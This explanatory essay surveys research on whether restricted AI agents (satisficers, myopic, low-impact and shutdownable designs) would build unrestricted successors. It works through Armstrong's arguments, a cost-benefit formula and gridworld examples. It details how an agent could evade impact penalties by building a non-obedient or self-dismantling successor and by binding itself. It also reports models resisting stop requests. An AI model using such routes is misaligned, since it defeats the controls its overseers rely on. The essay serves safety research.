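# Would restricted AI agents find it worthwhile to build unrestricted successors?

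## What restricted agents are, and when building a successor pays

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a program that repairs a company's software. A restricted agent has a limit built into its goal or its way of choosing between options, so that it lacks the usual reasons to gather power or resist correction. It might aim for only a certain amount of something, or look only a short way ahead. Researchers have proposed several such designs as a route to safe AI. Many of them face the objection that the agent could build, copy or start another agent that lacks the limit. How much this matters depends largely on whether the agent would gain anything by doing so.

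The case for limiting an AI agent's goals starts from the worry that almost any unlimited goal gives a capable agent some reason to seek money, computing power and continued operation, because these help with almost any task. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, a claim that Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Hudson (2026) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting the agent down and replacing it with a different one, so almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid the change.

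How far this predicts behaviour is disputed. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that a reason to survive need not outweigh its other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but thinks it may predict little unless one already knows the agent's final goals, though it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

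Current systems occasionally fail to comply with stop requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking that the request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weights model, had the highest overall rate in any setting, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Some models carried on even after verifying the request and gave unfinished work as the reason, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. On the command-line tasks, though, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, and the models' stated reasons may not be their real ones.

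Hudson points out that a designer who tries to forbid each dangerous act may find too many ways of blocking a correction to list, and a capable system may find some that people missed. Limiting the goal is meant to remove the reason for the whole class of acts. Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate what designers want with a system that finds a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They add that naive attempts to formalise such an objective usually reward unintended behaviour.

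### Four restricted designs

A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected score, which is the average score over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level. Someone who needs a clean hotel room for under 100 euros, and books one that qualifies without looking for a better one, is satisficing. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent with a target of nine paperclips. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser whose score stopped rising at nine would instead keep recounting its paperclips, because each recount makes it slightly surer of the total.

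A myopic agent cares only about results within a short period, or discounts later ones steeply. Formally, a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies the value of a result for each step of delay, and Hudson calls a goal myopic when that factor is zero. In a test from the essay *Open Problems with Myopia*, a myopic agent presses a button that gives it 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next episode (the next run of its task). Designers like myopia because an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later seems to have no motive to behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims after release.

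A low-impact agent pursues a task but loses points for changing the world, or its own power over the world, too much. It is like a house-sitter who waters the plants but otherwise leaves the house as it would have been had nobody come. That untouched house is the baseline, which the agent's scoring rule compares with the actual state. The points the agent loses for departing from the baseline are the impact penalty.

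A shutdownable agent neither resists nor seeks being switched off. A gardener like this would work until the owner told him to stop, without hiding to avoid the message or breaking a window to get sent home. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training an agent to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, while keeping ordinary preferences between outcomes that take equally long. Such an agent can still care a great deal about how well it does its job, but it won't give up anything to change how long it runs.

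### Successors and why the limit may not carry over

A successor is any agent that another agent builds, copies, alters or sets running, whether it replaces its maker or works beside it. An agent that rewrites its own goal therefore also makes a successor. Many authors use the word "subagent" instead. Hudson distinguishes sub-agents, which work for their maker, from successor agents, which take over from it, and calls all of an agent's descendants, however remote, "secondary agents". An unrestricted successor lacks its maker's limit but need not be smarter. For example, a copy of a myopic agent, edited to care about next year, would be an unrestricted successor.

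It is unclear exactly what counts as a successor. Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, asks whether a corporation, an employee, or an infectious idea that sets many people working to one end is a subagent. He later added, in *Tackling the subagent problem*, that an imperfect definition lets an agent build something just outside it. Hudson, who wants to penalise the creation of agents that resist correction, leaves the full definition open and suggests penalising, in the short term, actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. A flat rule against building successors is therefore hard to write, so it matters a great deal whether the agent has any reason to build one.

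A restricted agent may have a reason to build an unrestricted successor because most objectives score outcomes regardless of which agent brings them about. If the goal is that a hundred letters reach the post by noon, the score is the same whoever carries them. But the restriction often applies to one particular agent, limiting its computing time, where it may act from, or the power it may hold. In Armstrong's example, an agent that must achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can spend some of them creating another agent with the same aim and no such cap, provided the building itself fits under the cap. Similarly, a system that people keep in a sealed environment and use only for answering questions could stay there while it plans for an unsealed copy. An agent that wants to switch itself off also has no reason, from that wish alone, to switch off the agents it has made.

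A restricted agent has less to gain from building an unrestricted successor when its limit, like its goal, applies to the state of the world. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such designs, notes that a penalty of this kind applies equally whether the agent acts directly or through a subagent. Limits on the agent's own powers are easier to get around by building a successor. Researchers had already recognized this problem in 2015, when Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for agents that accept correction. One of their requirements was that any new agents such an agent creates also accept correction.

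### The building condition

An available option need not be an attractive one. Making a successor uses up resources, the result may turn out badly, and people may notice. The comparison that the agent faces fits on one line. The line is bookkeeping, a way of keeping the considerations apart, and carries no theory of its own. The agent builds if

(1 − d)[qS + (1 − q)F] + dC − c > D

where every score is the maker's own, already discounted for delay:

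- D is its score for doing the task itself.
- S is its score if the successor serves it.
- F is its score if the successor goes astray.
- C is its score if people catch the work.
- c is the cost of building.
- d is the chance that people catch the work.
- q is the chance that the successor serves its maker.

The left-hand side is the agent's expected payoff from building a successor. With probability d, the work is discovered and the agent gets C. Otherwise the agent has its successor, which serves it with probability q and fails to serve it with probability 1 − q. The cost of building is subtracted in every case.

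q measures a successor's loyalty to its maker and does not account for human interests. The formula therefore counts as a success the outcome designers fear most, in which a maker with bad aims builds a successor that serves it perfectly and is free of the limit that kept those aims in check.

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose the agent scores 0.80 by doing the task itself and 0.95 through a loyal successor. A disloyal successor is worth nothing to it, and discovery leaves it with 0.5. Building costs 0.02 and the chance of discovery is 0.1. If the successor is 90% likely to be loyal, building scores

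0.9 × (0.90 × 0.95) + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.7995,

which falls just short of 0.80, and the agent does the job itself. If the successor is 95% likely to be loyal, the same sum gives 0.842 and the agent builds.

The threshold is high because a loyal successor adds only 0.15 to the agent's score, while a disloyal one takes away all 0.80. With loyalty at 95%, raising the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the score from building to 0.762, well below the 0.80 the agent scores alone. An agent that already scores 0.90 alone would not build even a successor certain to be loyal, because building would score only 0.885 at the original 0.1 chance of discovery. Building is most attractive to agents that do the task poorly themselves but could make a successor that does it well. That combination is awkward because making a good successor is itself a demanding task.

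The four limits affect different terms. Steep discounting shrinks S when the benefits of the successor's work come late. An impact penalty lowers D, but may leave S unchanged if the penalty counts only the maker's direct actions. An agent with no preference about how long it runs gains nothing from a successor's ability to survive a shutdown order.

Much of the disagreement is about the size of these terms. Armstrong, who argues that satisficers tend to turn themselves into maximisers, assumes that the conversion is simple compared with the task, so c is small, and that the new agent still pursues the old goal, so q is high. Thornley expects the opposite. An agent can easily make a perfect copy of itself, but the copy keeps the limit. To remove the limit without damaging the capabilities, the agent would probably have to run some kind of training, and it would then have its own alignment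 problem of getting the new agent to do what its maker wants. That lowers q. People can also watch for training, which raises d. The alignment problem gets harder as the gap in ability between maker and successor grows. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they act on, the maker decides exactly what its successor is like, but the successor has to handle situations that the maker cannot understand.

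### Having a reason and being indifferent

How large a deterrent must be depends on whether the agent gains from building a successor or is indifferent. If there is no risk of discovery or disloyalty (d = 0 and q = 1), an agent that scores 0.95 through a successor and 0.80 alone will build unless the deterrent exceeds 0.15, while any deterrent above zero will stop an agent that scores 0.80 either way.

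Thornley illustrates the second case with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which free flavour you get, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. If you have no preference among the flavours on the wheel, you wouldn't pay a dollar, or even a cent. In the same way, a small cost can decide what an agent does if it is designed to be indifferent. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, suggests that the problem of unstoppable successors is solved if agents build their successors mostly from parts on the open market and society ensures that successors with a built-in stop function are always cheaper to make from those parts. That would work for an agent indifferent between the two kinds, but a one-cent discount wouldn't change the choice of an agent that stands to gain 0.15 from the unstoppable kind.

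When an action requires an indifferent agent to give up nothing, the agent has no reason to take it or avoid it. Hudson points out that an agent that does not care about being corrected may therefore still block corrections if it loses nothing by doing so, and that the people who set up the correction channel should make sure that disrupting it requires the agent to give up at least something.

Satisficers are indifferent in another way, and small penalties do not steer them. Suppose the numbers are as above, with loyalty at 90%, and the agent has a set level of 0.75. Doing the task itself scores 0.80 and building scores 0.7995. Both clear the level, so both are acceptable, even though building is slightly worse. One reader of Armstrong's essay remarked that such an agent needs some sort of tie-breaker, and the definition of a satisficer does not supply one. To rule out building, people would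 have to push its score below 0.75. Raising the chance of discovery to 0.2 would not be enough, since building would still score 0.764. At 0.3 it would score about 0.73, and the agent would have to do the task itself.

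## The case that a modest goal is well served by an unrestricted successor

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a powerful successor would be useful even to a satisficer with a low target, which seems to have little use for one. The satisficer in the paper aims for an expected nine paperclips, so it stops once it is 90% sure of ten. Its successor is the same agent with its decision rule rewritten.

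His argument starts from a comparison. Write U for the agent's score and E(U) for its expected score. Then

E(U, with a maximiser of U at work) ≥ E(U, with a satisficer of U at work).

An unrestricted successor would serve a modest goal well because a satisficer sometimes passes over the best option, which a maximiser with the same abilities would take. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

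Armstrong then supposes that the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target. It could carry out the plan itself, or turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to the maximiser. By the earlier comparison, becoming a maximiser scores at least as well, so it reaches the target too. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, as he expects for an agent that already improves itself, then rewriting is easier. He concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless designers can write a very good ban on every variant of this self-rewriting.

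### Whether the premises hold

Readers of the essay first objected to the comparison. They said a satisficer can be more cautious than a maximiser, and might take a certain 20 paperclips over a 90% chance of an astronomical number. Armstrong replied that this caution is what lowers the satisficer's expected score, which is true on his definitions.

Another reader thought that an agent with several targets would be safer, because a maximiser of one quantity could ruin the others. Armstrong replied that the agent can combine its targets into one by requiring the smallest margin by which it beats any of them to be above zero. A maximiser of that margin would pursue all the targets. The reply works, but the agent must give its successor the whole goal correctly, because a successor that maximises only part of it could miss the other targets.

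The later steps are weaker, because a successor that does "at least as well" has no special appeal to an agent that doesn't want more. One reader asked why a satisficer with a high enough expected score would not stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not, since an agent content to remain one forever would never get anything done. Here Armstrong treats staying a satisficer as doing nothing. An agent that expects to make ten paperclips tomorrow already expects to reach its target. If its current plans fall short, it can make the decisions a maximiser would make without rewriting itself, as someone else in the discussion remarked.

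The appeal to ease also has a gap, because a satisficer would favor the easier route only if it disliked effort or happened to consider easy options first.

One reader, writing as BruceyB, did find a case in which a satisficer positively prefers to change. Sally, who has a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, ten. As a satisficer she knows that she will accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Before the toss, then, she can expect only

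½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will hold out for the ten, and her expected score will be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her target, which she would miss if she stayed the same.

Armstrong added a mention of this example to his essay. The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would commit to refusing the nine and would gain nothing from rewriting herself. Armstrong inferred that a satisficer of that kind would in many situations behave like a maximiser anyway. A reader answered that it would still differ wherever several strategies cleared the target, because its old tie-breaking rule would then choose among them. Sally also doesn't need to become a general maximiser, because a rule that made her refuse the first prize would serve her equally well and be far less dangerous to everyone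 else.

### Setting a maximiser to work

Tim Tyler, another of the essay's readers, thought the greater danger was what satisficers might build, rather than what they want to become. He wrote that building a "minion" that gathers resources and maximises is fairly often a simple and effective way to reach a modest target. The satisficer is soon satisfied, after which the minion may carry on unsupervised.

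This argument is stronger than Armstrong's, and it applies to an agent that cannot alter its own code. It also explains why we are not protected when the maker is satisfied, since its stopping rule switches off only the maker. The successor need not even be a maximiser. As one reply pointed out, a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could be very dangerous without coming close to maximising anything.

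Tyler had met the problem earlier, while considering how to build a superintelligent machine that people could switch off. In *Stopping Superintelligence* he imagines people telling such a machine to stop, then facing its minions and hired help, who are still trying to finish the job. Subcontracting increases the machine's powers, so it may have a positive reason to do it. He proposes a quiet period before switch-off, in which the machine scores only if none of its former work is continuing, which gives it a reason to call off its subcontractors. He would also have it count the machines it builds as parts of its own body. He thought such measures would be "pretty effective", though they depend on the designers being able to specify what the machine has built or hired.

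Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in terms of laziness in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can we just make it lazy?* describes a person who hates work and sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind to do it all. That person has a motive to build the mind, because it saves work. The second example is an AI that doesn't mind work and merely stops when the job is done. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, once it was smart enough, this AI would probably find building the harder-working mind just as easy. They write that "satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." Only the second agent is a true satisficer, and the claim about it concerns what it would be willing to do, not what it would have a motive to do.

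*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* also argues that training is unlikely to produce lasting laziness. It imagines developers penalising an AI, over many practice problems, for doing more than a task needs. It predicts that this would be a shallow fix that would fail by the time the AI could cure cancer, because "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler structure for planning than "push a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder". It bases this on the general pattern of past research and offers no experiment that tests it. If this is right, developers would lack a reliable satisficer even before any successor was built.

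### Permission and preference

Armstrong's own later work puts the difference between allowing a maximiser and preferring one into symbols. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, a post of 2017, he describes a satisficer as an agent that maximises g(E(U)), where g is 0 below the set level and 1 from that level upwards. Suppose policy p has a higher expected score than policy q. A maximiser must choose p. For the satisficer, all that follows is

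g(E(U given p)) ≥ g(E(U given q)),

so p is permissible, and q may be too. Armstrong says that this change from > to ≥ is why satisficers can become maximisers, while maximisers do not become satisficers.

On this account the title of the 2011 essay claims too much, except in cases like Sally's. By 2015 Armstrong had moved to a different complaint, that the definition leaves a satisficer's behaviour open. It doesn't require the agent to do the minimum or to leave the rest of the world alone, though people picture an agent that does both. In *Defining a limited satisficer* he tries to list the properties such an agent would need. It would not effectively help a maximiser of its own score, effectively resist an agent trying to minimise that score, or make large changes for small gains. The first condition would rule out building a maximising successor, but Armstrong presents it as a feature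 to aim for and doesn't say how to program it.

A reply to that post points out that a fully specified satisficer has a scoring function, a threshold and an order in which it considers options, and that it takes the first option that passes. A well-behaved satisficer starts with options that take little effort and have few side effects. To dim a room, it would consider the curtains long before a satellite to block the sun. Whether it builds a successor then depends on how early that option comes up. If the order reflects only the satisficer's own effort, building a maximiser could come up early, as Armstrong assumed in 2011. If the order also reflects what the successor would go on to do, the option should come up very late. Another reader warned that if making ten paperclips takes about the same effort as making ten paperclips while killing everyone, the agent may do whichever its search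 finds first. Armstrong agreed that this was the problem.

The same gap can arise within a single agent. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, observes that many steps of reasoning offer a choice between any good solution and the best one, and that the best may be just as easy to pick. An agent could therefore drift into hard optimisation without building a complete successor. The entry calls satisficing "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer is willing to build another satisficer but also willing to build a maximiser. In 2017 Armstrong went further and denied that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because in some situations they would rather become maximisers. Sally's game show is such a situation, so he is right on this point, though it takes a contrived set-up to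 show it.

### Adding a ceiling

If the trouble is that a satisficer permits too much, one remedy is to forbid scores that are too high. Armstrong explores this in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), where a "doubly bounded satisficer" must keep its expected score between two levels, q and r. Although an ordinary satisficer is free to turn itself into a maximiser of U, this agent will not in general do so, because a maximiser's expected score might be above r.

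Requiring an agent's expected score to be very close to a target can have odd results. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the agent sees two numbers drawn at random from that range and chooses one as its score. If the target is ½, picking at random is a good policy. If the target is ⅔, the agent has to take the higher number every time, and so behaves exactly like a maximiser. For targets in between, it may follow a patchwork rule, such as taking the higher number when both are above ½ and otherwise picking at random. Armstrong says that no natural scoring function would lead a maximiser to this policy. He gives the policy's average score as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48, because the higher of two numbers that are both above ½ averages 5/6, not the ⅓ he uses. His point still holds if the target is 25/48.

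The ceiling does less for safety than it seems to, because it applies to an average. Suppose the agent must keep its expected score between 0.45 and 0.55, and that an all-out maximiser would score 1. The agent can build the maximiser and toss a coin to decide whether to start it. If doing nothing scores 0, the agent's expected score is 0.5, which is within bounds, yet there is an even chance that the maximiser will run. Armstrong recognised this flaw. When a reader worried that the agent would gather resources to make sure of staying in range, he answered that nothing required it to. But he added that it could follow a maximiser's policy with some deliberate inefficiency mixed in, and so "isn't really any better".

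The ceiling also does not remove every reason for self-modification. Suppose three actions score 0, 4 and 11, and an agent must keep its expected score strictly between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one action at random before the agent chooses. If the 11 is removed, no choice between 0 and 4 can bring the agent into range. Before the removal, however, it could commit itself to picking 0 over 4, 4 over 11 and 11 over 0. These choices are circular, but they average 5. The agent therefore gains by binding its later self, as Sally did, though it does not become a maximiser of U. Armstrong told a reader that agents of this type are highly unstable and would usually turn into something else very fast.

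### Satisficers that count the cost

Late in the discussion of the 2011 essay, a reader objected that Armstrong had defined "satisficer" wrongly. On an older definition, a satisficer weighs all the costs of a decision, including the cost of working out what to do. A maximiser's score is p, the number of paperclips, while this agent's score is p − c, where c is the cost of optimising. It stops when another paperclip would cost more than it is worth, and since it already knows what maximising costs, it has no reason to become a maximiser of p. The reply was that such an agent is itself a maximiser whose score includes the costs. The objector accepted this for some definitions but held that the agent still wouldn't seek as many paperclips as possible.

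Both are right, and for successors the result depends on whose computing counts towards the cost c. Suppose that the agent working alone makes 20 paperclips and uses 8 units of computing, for a score of 12. It could instead use 1 unit to build a maximiser that makes 30 paperclips and uses 25 units of its own. If c includes only the maker's computing, building scores 30 − 1 = 29, and the objection backfires because handing the work to a maximiser saves the maker effort. If c includes all the computing that results from the maker's decision, building scores 30 − 26 = 4, which is less than 12, so the agent does the job itself. A satisficer that counts computing therefore has no reason to build a wasteful successor, provided that it also counts the computing the successor uses.

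### Capped scores and the push for certainty

Several readers meant something else again by a satisficer: an agent whose score stops rising at some point. Armstrong's essay itself runs this together with his own definition in one place. The two differ in where the limit sits. With p for the number of paperclips and a limit of nine,

- a satisficing rule asks that E(p) reach 9, and is equally content with anything above it;
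- a capped, or bounded, score leads the agent to maximise E(min(p, 9)), the average of a score that never exceeds 9.

If both agents are offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 paperclips, the satisficer accepts because the expected number is ten. The agent with the capped score values the gamble at only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, so it would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. For the same reason, it wouldn't hand its work to a maximiser of p, which would take such gambles. Armstrong conceded this but replied that an agent with a capped score doesn't need to become a maximiser because it already is one.

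An agent with a capped score can still benefit from building a stronger successor. Suppose an agent scores 1 if at least ten paperclips exist at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. Working alone, it can make this 99% likely. A successor with better instruments could make it 99.9% likely by guarding the paperclips and replacing any that went missing. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would accept either option. An agent that maximizes its expected score would gain 0.009 from the successor, so it will build one if doing so takes no resources and carries no risk. A still stronger successor that reached 99.99% would add another 0.0009.

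The LessWrong entry makes the same point with an AI whose only task is to paint one car pink. The AI prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If there is always another plan that uses slightly more energy and is slightly more likely to work, the AI will use all the energy it can reach. Bostrom, as *Superintelligence 12* summarises him, argues likewise about an agent that wants only ten paperclips. The tendency may be quite general, as Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance.

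Penalising extra paperclips doesn't solve the problem. When a reader suggested an agent whose goal was exactly nine paperclips, Armstrong replied that the agent would take over the universe to build better ways of checking that there were exactly nine.

That reply assumes that taking over the universe is safe for the agent, which is a large assumption for an agent that cares only about certainty. An agent already 99% sure of reaching its goal can gain at most one percentage point. Suppose a loyal successor would raise its chance to 99.9% and a disloyal one would leave it with no paperclips. The agent would then need to be more than 99.1% sure of the successor's loyalty (0.99 ÷ 0.999) before building it improved the odds, even if building it used no resources. Another reader of the 2011 essay noted that grabbing power provokes opposition and may end in defeat, so an agent with modest aims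 might do better to make modest requests. Wanting more certainty does give the agent a reason to build a successor, but it is also a reason to avoid any step that adds a new risk of failure.

### What motive remains when building is free

An agent with a capped score has reason to build a successor because of its goal, and a successor with the same capped goal would satisfy that goal perfectly well. Such a successor would not be strictly unrestricted. The cap limits how many paperclips the agents want, but it doesn't limit how hard they work for them.

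A satisficer's reason to build a successor depends on how its set level compares with the score it can reach alone. If it scores 0.80 alone and its set level is 0.75, it has no reason to build, even if a loyal successor would score 0.95 with no risk or other drawback. If its set level is 0.90, it has a compelling reason, since no other option is acceptable. The successor also has to be more capable than its maker, because a maximiser with the same abilities could only make choices already open to the satisficer. The exception is a satisficer that, like Sally, cannot trust its own later choices.

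Designers can therefore remove most of a satisficer's motive to build a maximiser by giving it a goal well within its reach. But an easy goal gives it no motive to refrain. If it considers building a maximiser before it considers the ordinary way of doing the job, it will build one, even if it has no preference for doing so.

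## How a low-impact agent can lower its penalty by building a successor

A low-impact agent may gain a lot by building an unrestricted successor, because a penalty for impact lowers its score, and it can avoid the penalty if another agent does the work. An ordinary satisficer can build such a successor without gaining anything. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of posts begun in 2020, Armstrong worked out when a low-impact agent gains this way, focusing on penalties for changes in the agent's own power.

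### A penalty on power

The best known of these penalties comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that Alex Turner and colleagues developed. Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that designers give the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and subtract points for changes in its ability to achieve other goals. An agent that could achieve few goals yesterday and many today has probably gained power, and it loses points for that change even if it never uses its new abilities.

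In symbols, the agent's score for taking action a in state s is

R₀(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where:

- R₀ is the score for the task itself.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is what the agent could expect to score on another goal, i, if it took action a now and from then on pursued goal i as well as it could.
- λ is the weight that the designers put on the penalty.

The other goals serve only to measure the agent's power, so nobody needs to want them achieved. Qᵢ is how well the agent would do if it dropped its task and pursued goal i. The agent has no plan to do this, but the formula bases its penalty on Qᵢ.

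Victoria Krakovna and colleagues use a similar formula that compares two states of the world, the actual one and a baseline. Armstrong sets out both formulas in *Appendix*, an early post of the series, along with two ways of choosing the baseline:

- Under the **inaction baseline**, it is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- Under the **stepwise inaction baseline**, it is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last turn only.

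Suppose, as an invented example, that the only other goal is to reach a certain square, which is worth 1 point, and that the discount factor is 0.9. An agent eight turns away could expect 0.9⁸ = 0.430. Taking two steps towards the square raises this to 0.9⁶ = 0.531. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty for the second step is 0.531 − 0.430 = 0.101, before weighting. Under the stepwise baseline it is only 0.531 − 0.478 = 0.053, because the comparison is with standing still seven turns away. If the agent then stops, the penalty stays at 0.101 every turn under the inaction baseline but falls to zero under the stepwise baseline, because an idle agent's actual state is always the same as its stepwise baseline.

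### The robot and the two buttons

Armstrong gathered his argument into one long post in February 2020, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The post uses a gridworld, a small map of squares where a robot moves one square per turn. The robot can also handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. It can assemble three parts beside it into a second robot with the same abilities.

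The robot's task is worth 1 point, discounted for delay, the first time *any* robot steps onto a blue button far to the east. The penalty depends on the robot's power to achieve another goal, which is to get a robot onto a red button eight turns from the start. Suppose for now that the designers use the inaction baseline and penalise only gains in power. The robot is then penalised whenever it is less than eight turns from the red button.

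Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes 9 turns and passes close to the red button, while the winding one takes 28 turns and stays clear of it. A one-way door just before the blue button prevents a robot that took the winding corridor from getting back to the red button quickly. If the weight on the penalty is high, the robot takes the winding corridor, as its designers intended.

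But the robot can also assemble the successor, send it down the short corridor and stay at home. When the successor is one square from the red button, it could step onto it next turn, so its expected score on the red-button goal would be γ, the discount factor. The penalty formula counts only what the robot itself could achieve, and the robot is still eight turns away, with an expected score of γ⁸, the same as at the start. The penalty is therefore zero, and the robot still collects the point for the blue button because either machine can complete the task.

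Armstrong then removes the one-way door. Even the winding corridor now ends too close to the red button, so the robot incurs a penalty whichever way it walks. Building the successor becomes the way to do the task with the lowest penalty, and it could remain so even if building it incurred some penalty.

### Why the builder must give up control

This method lets the robot escape the penalty only if its successor will not obey it. Suppose that the successor stands next to the red button and would obey if the robot shouted "go south". The robot could then get the red button pressed in one turn, so its expected score on that goal would rise to γ and it would incur the penalty. An obedient successor therefore adds to the robot's power as the formula measures it.

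Armstrong sees two problems with adding the successor's power to the penalty to close the gap. There is no definition of a successor, and designers would need to know what the successor could have done. The robot might send a mindless machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a rolling boulder. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and a machine with fixed programming is not obviously different.

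The successor is still partly restricted under the inaction baseline. Armstrong moves the red button into the short corridor, so any robot using that corridor has to cross it. As the successor approaches, the first robot could get the red-button point by waiting, so its expected score on that goal rises from γ⁷ to 1. It therefore receives a heavy penalty, and would do better to send the successor the long way round. The restriction has changed from "do not become able to press the red button" to "do not press it".

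A variation shows how much weaker the second rule is. Armstrong supposes that the red button gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The successor can walk onto it, wait one extra turn and walk off, leaving the score unchanged. The first robot cannot do the same without penalty, because the formula assumes that, once on the button, it would stay for an odd number of turns.

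The robot can also lower its penalty by altering its own body. If it made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight down the short corridor without ever becoming able to reach the red button. Armstrong concludes that the general weakness is measuring an agent's power by its future options, since an agent that can bind itself can change the measurement. Building a successor is a convenient way to do this because the successor can bind itself very precisely.

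In an extreme case, Armstrong imagines a successor built around its maker, with the maker sealed inside. The successor has promised to obey the maker in certain circumstances that will never arise. The maker's official power therefore stays the same, while the successor gathers as much power as it likes.

### How long the building may take

Building takes time, and the robot's score shrinks with delay. Let b be the number of turns that building takes, s the length of the successor's route, and L the length of the penalty-free route that the robot could walk itself. If building brings no penalty, the robot builds when

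γ^(b + s) > γ^L,

which, for any discount factor between 0 and 1, means b + s < L. In Armstrong's gridworld, b + 9 must be less than 28, so the robot has up to 18 turns to assemble its successor.

In an invented case, the long route takes 20 turns, the short route takes 8 and the discount factor is 0.9. If building takes 5 turns, the robot scores 0.9¹³ = 0.254 through a successor and 0.9²⁰ = 0.122 by walking. The scores are equal when building takes 12 turns, and if it takes longer, the robot walks. The discount factor changes the size of the gain but not this break-even point. At 0.99, the robot scores 0.878 through the same successor and 0.818 by walking, a gain of 0.060 instead of 0.133, so a patient agent is easier to deter with a small extra penalty.

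The robot could also take the short route itself, scoring 0.430 minus the penalty in the invented case. Without parts available, it would do this if the total penalty were below 0.309 and take the long route if it were higher. With parts available, it would take the short route only if the penalty were below 0.176, and would otherwise build a successor. The long route, which the designers wanted, is then never the best choice, even if the penalty is given more weight.

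A strict penalty also makes an agent willing to build a less reliable successor. If a successor that goes astray is worth nothing, the robot in this example builds as long as the successor is more than 48% likely to press the blue button (0.122 ÷ 0.254). In the first worked example of the building condition, where the agent could score 0.80 alone, the figure was just over 90%. The threshold is lower here because the penalty leaves the robot able to achieve so little by itself. The robot still could not recall its successor, and how much that should worry it is a separate question.

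The condition is harder to meet when no long detour exists, since the successor then saves little time. It is easier to meet when the successor can gain abilities that the penalty keeps its maker from gaining. *Appendix* gives the example of a corridor lined with alcoves. Any robot that enters an alcove can then teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The red button is out of reach on foot, so the penalty depends on how near the robot is to an alcove. The first robot zigzags along the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest alcove. Its successor can walk straight into an alcove and teleport to the blue button. Armstrong says that building the successor is worthwhile as long as the walk takes three turns longer than the building.

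### Building without setting off the penalty

The argument so far has treated building the successor as free of penalty, and Armstrong has to show that it can be. The robot writes the successor's program early, makes it hard to change, and adds the legs last. It does this because a nearly finished successor that it could still reprogram for any goal would count as extra power.

The successor's program also affects the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the successor does nothing until it sees that its maker is not pursuing the red-button goal. After that it acts freely, subject to the restriction on pressing the button. The penalty depends on what would happen if the maker did pursue that goal, in which case the successor would stay inactive and change nothing. Because the maker is not actually pursuing it, the successor starts work.

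*In theory*, another post in the series, gives a more general version for Turner's formula. It assumes that the agent can build the successor in a single action, which separates the effect of having a successor from the effect of assembling one. The successor watches its maker's next move and takes itself apart if the maker turns to one of the other goals, leaving the maker's prospects as they would have been without it. Otherwise the successor carries on. The difference inside the formula is zero for every goal, so the agent incurs no penalty for creating the successor.

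One reader summarized a simpler method, in which the agent builds a successor slightly worse than itself at each of the other goals and then releases it. The agent still does best at any of those goals by pursuing it unaided, so its measured power does not change.

Armstrong goes further in *In theory* and argues that building a successor might be the best way to keep the penalty low. Most useful actions change how well an agent could achieve some goal, and the agent can't offset each change exactly. An intelligent successor could offset them all at once by helping or hindering its maker by the right amount on each goal. An agent with a large penalty would then have a reason to build one even if doing so didn't help with its task.

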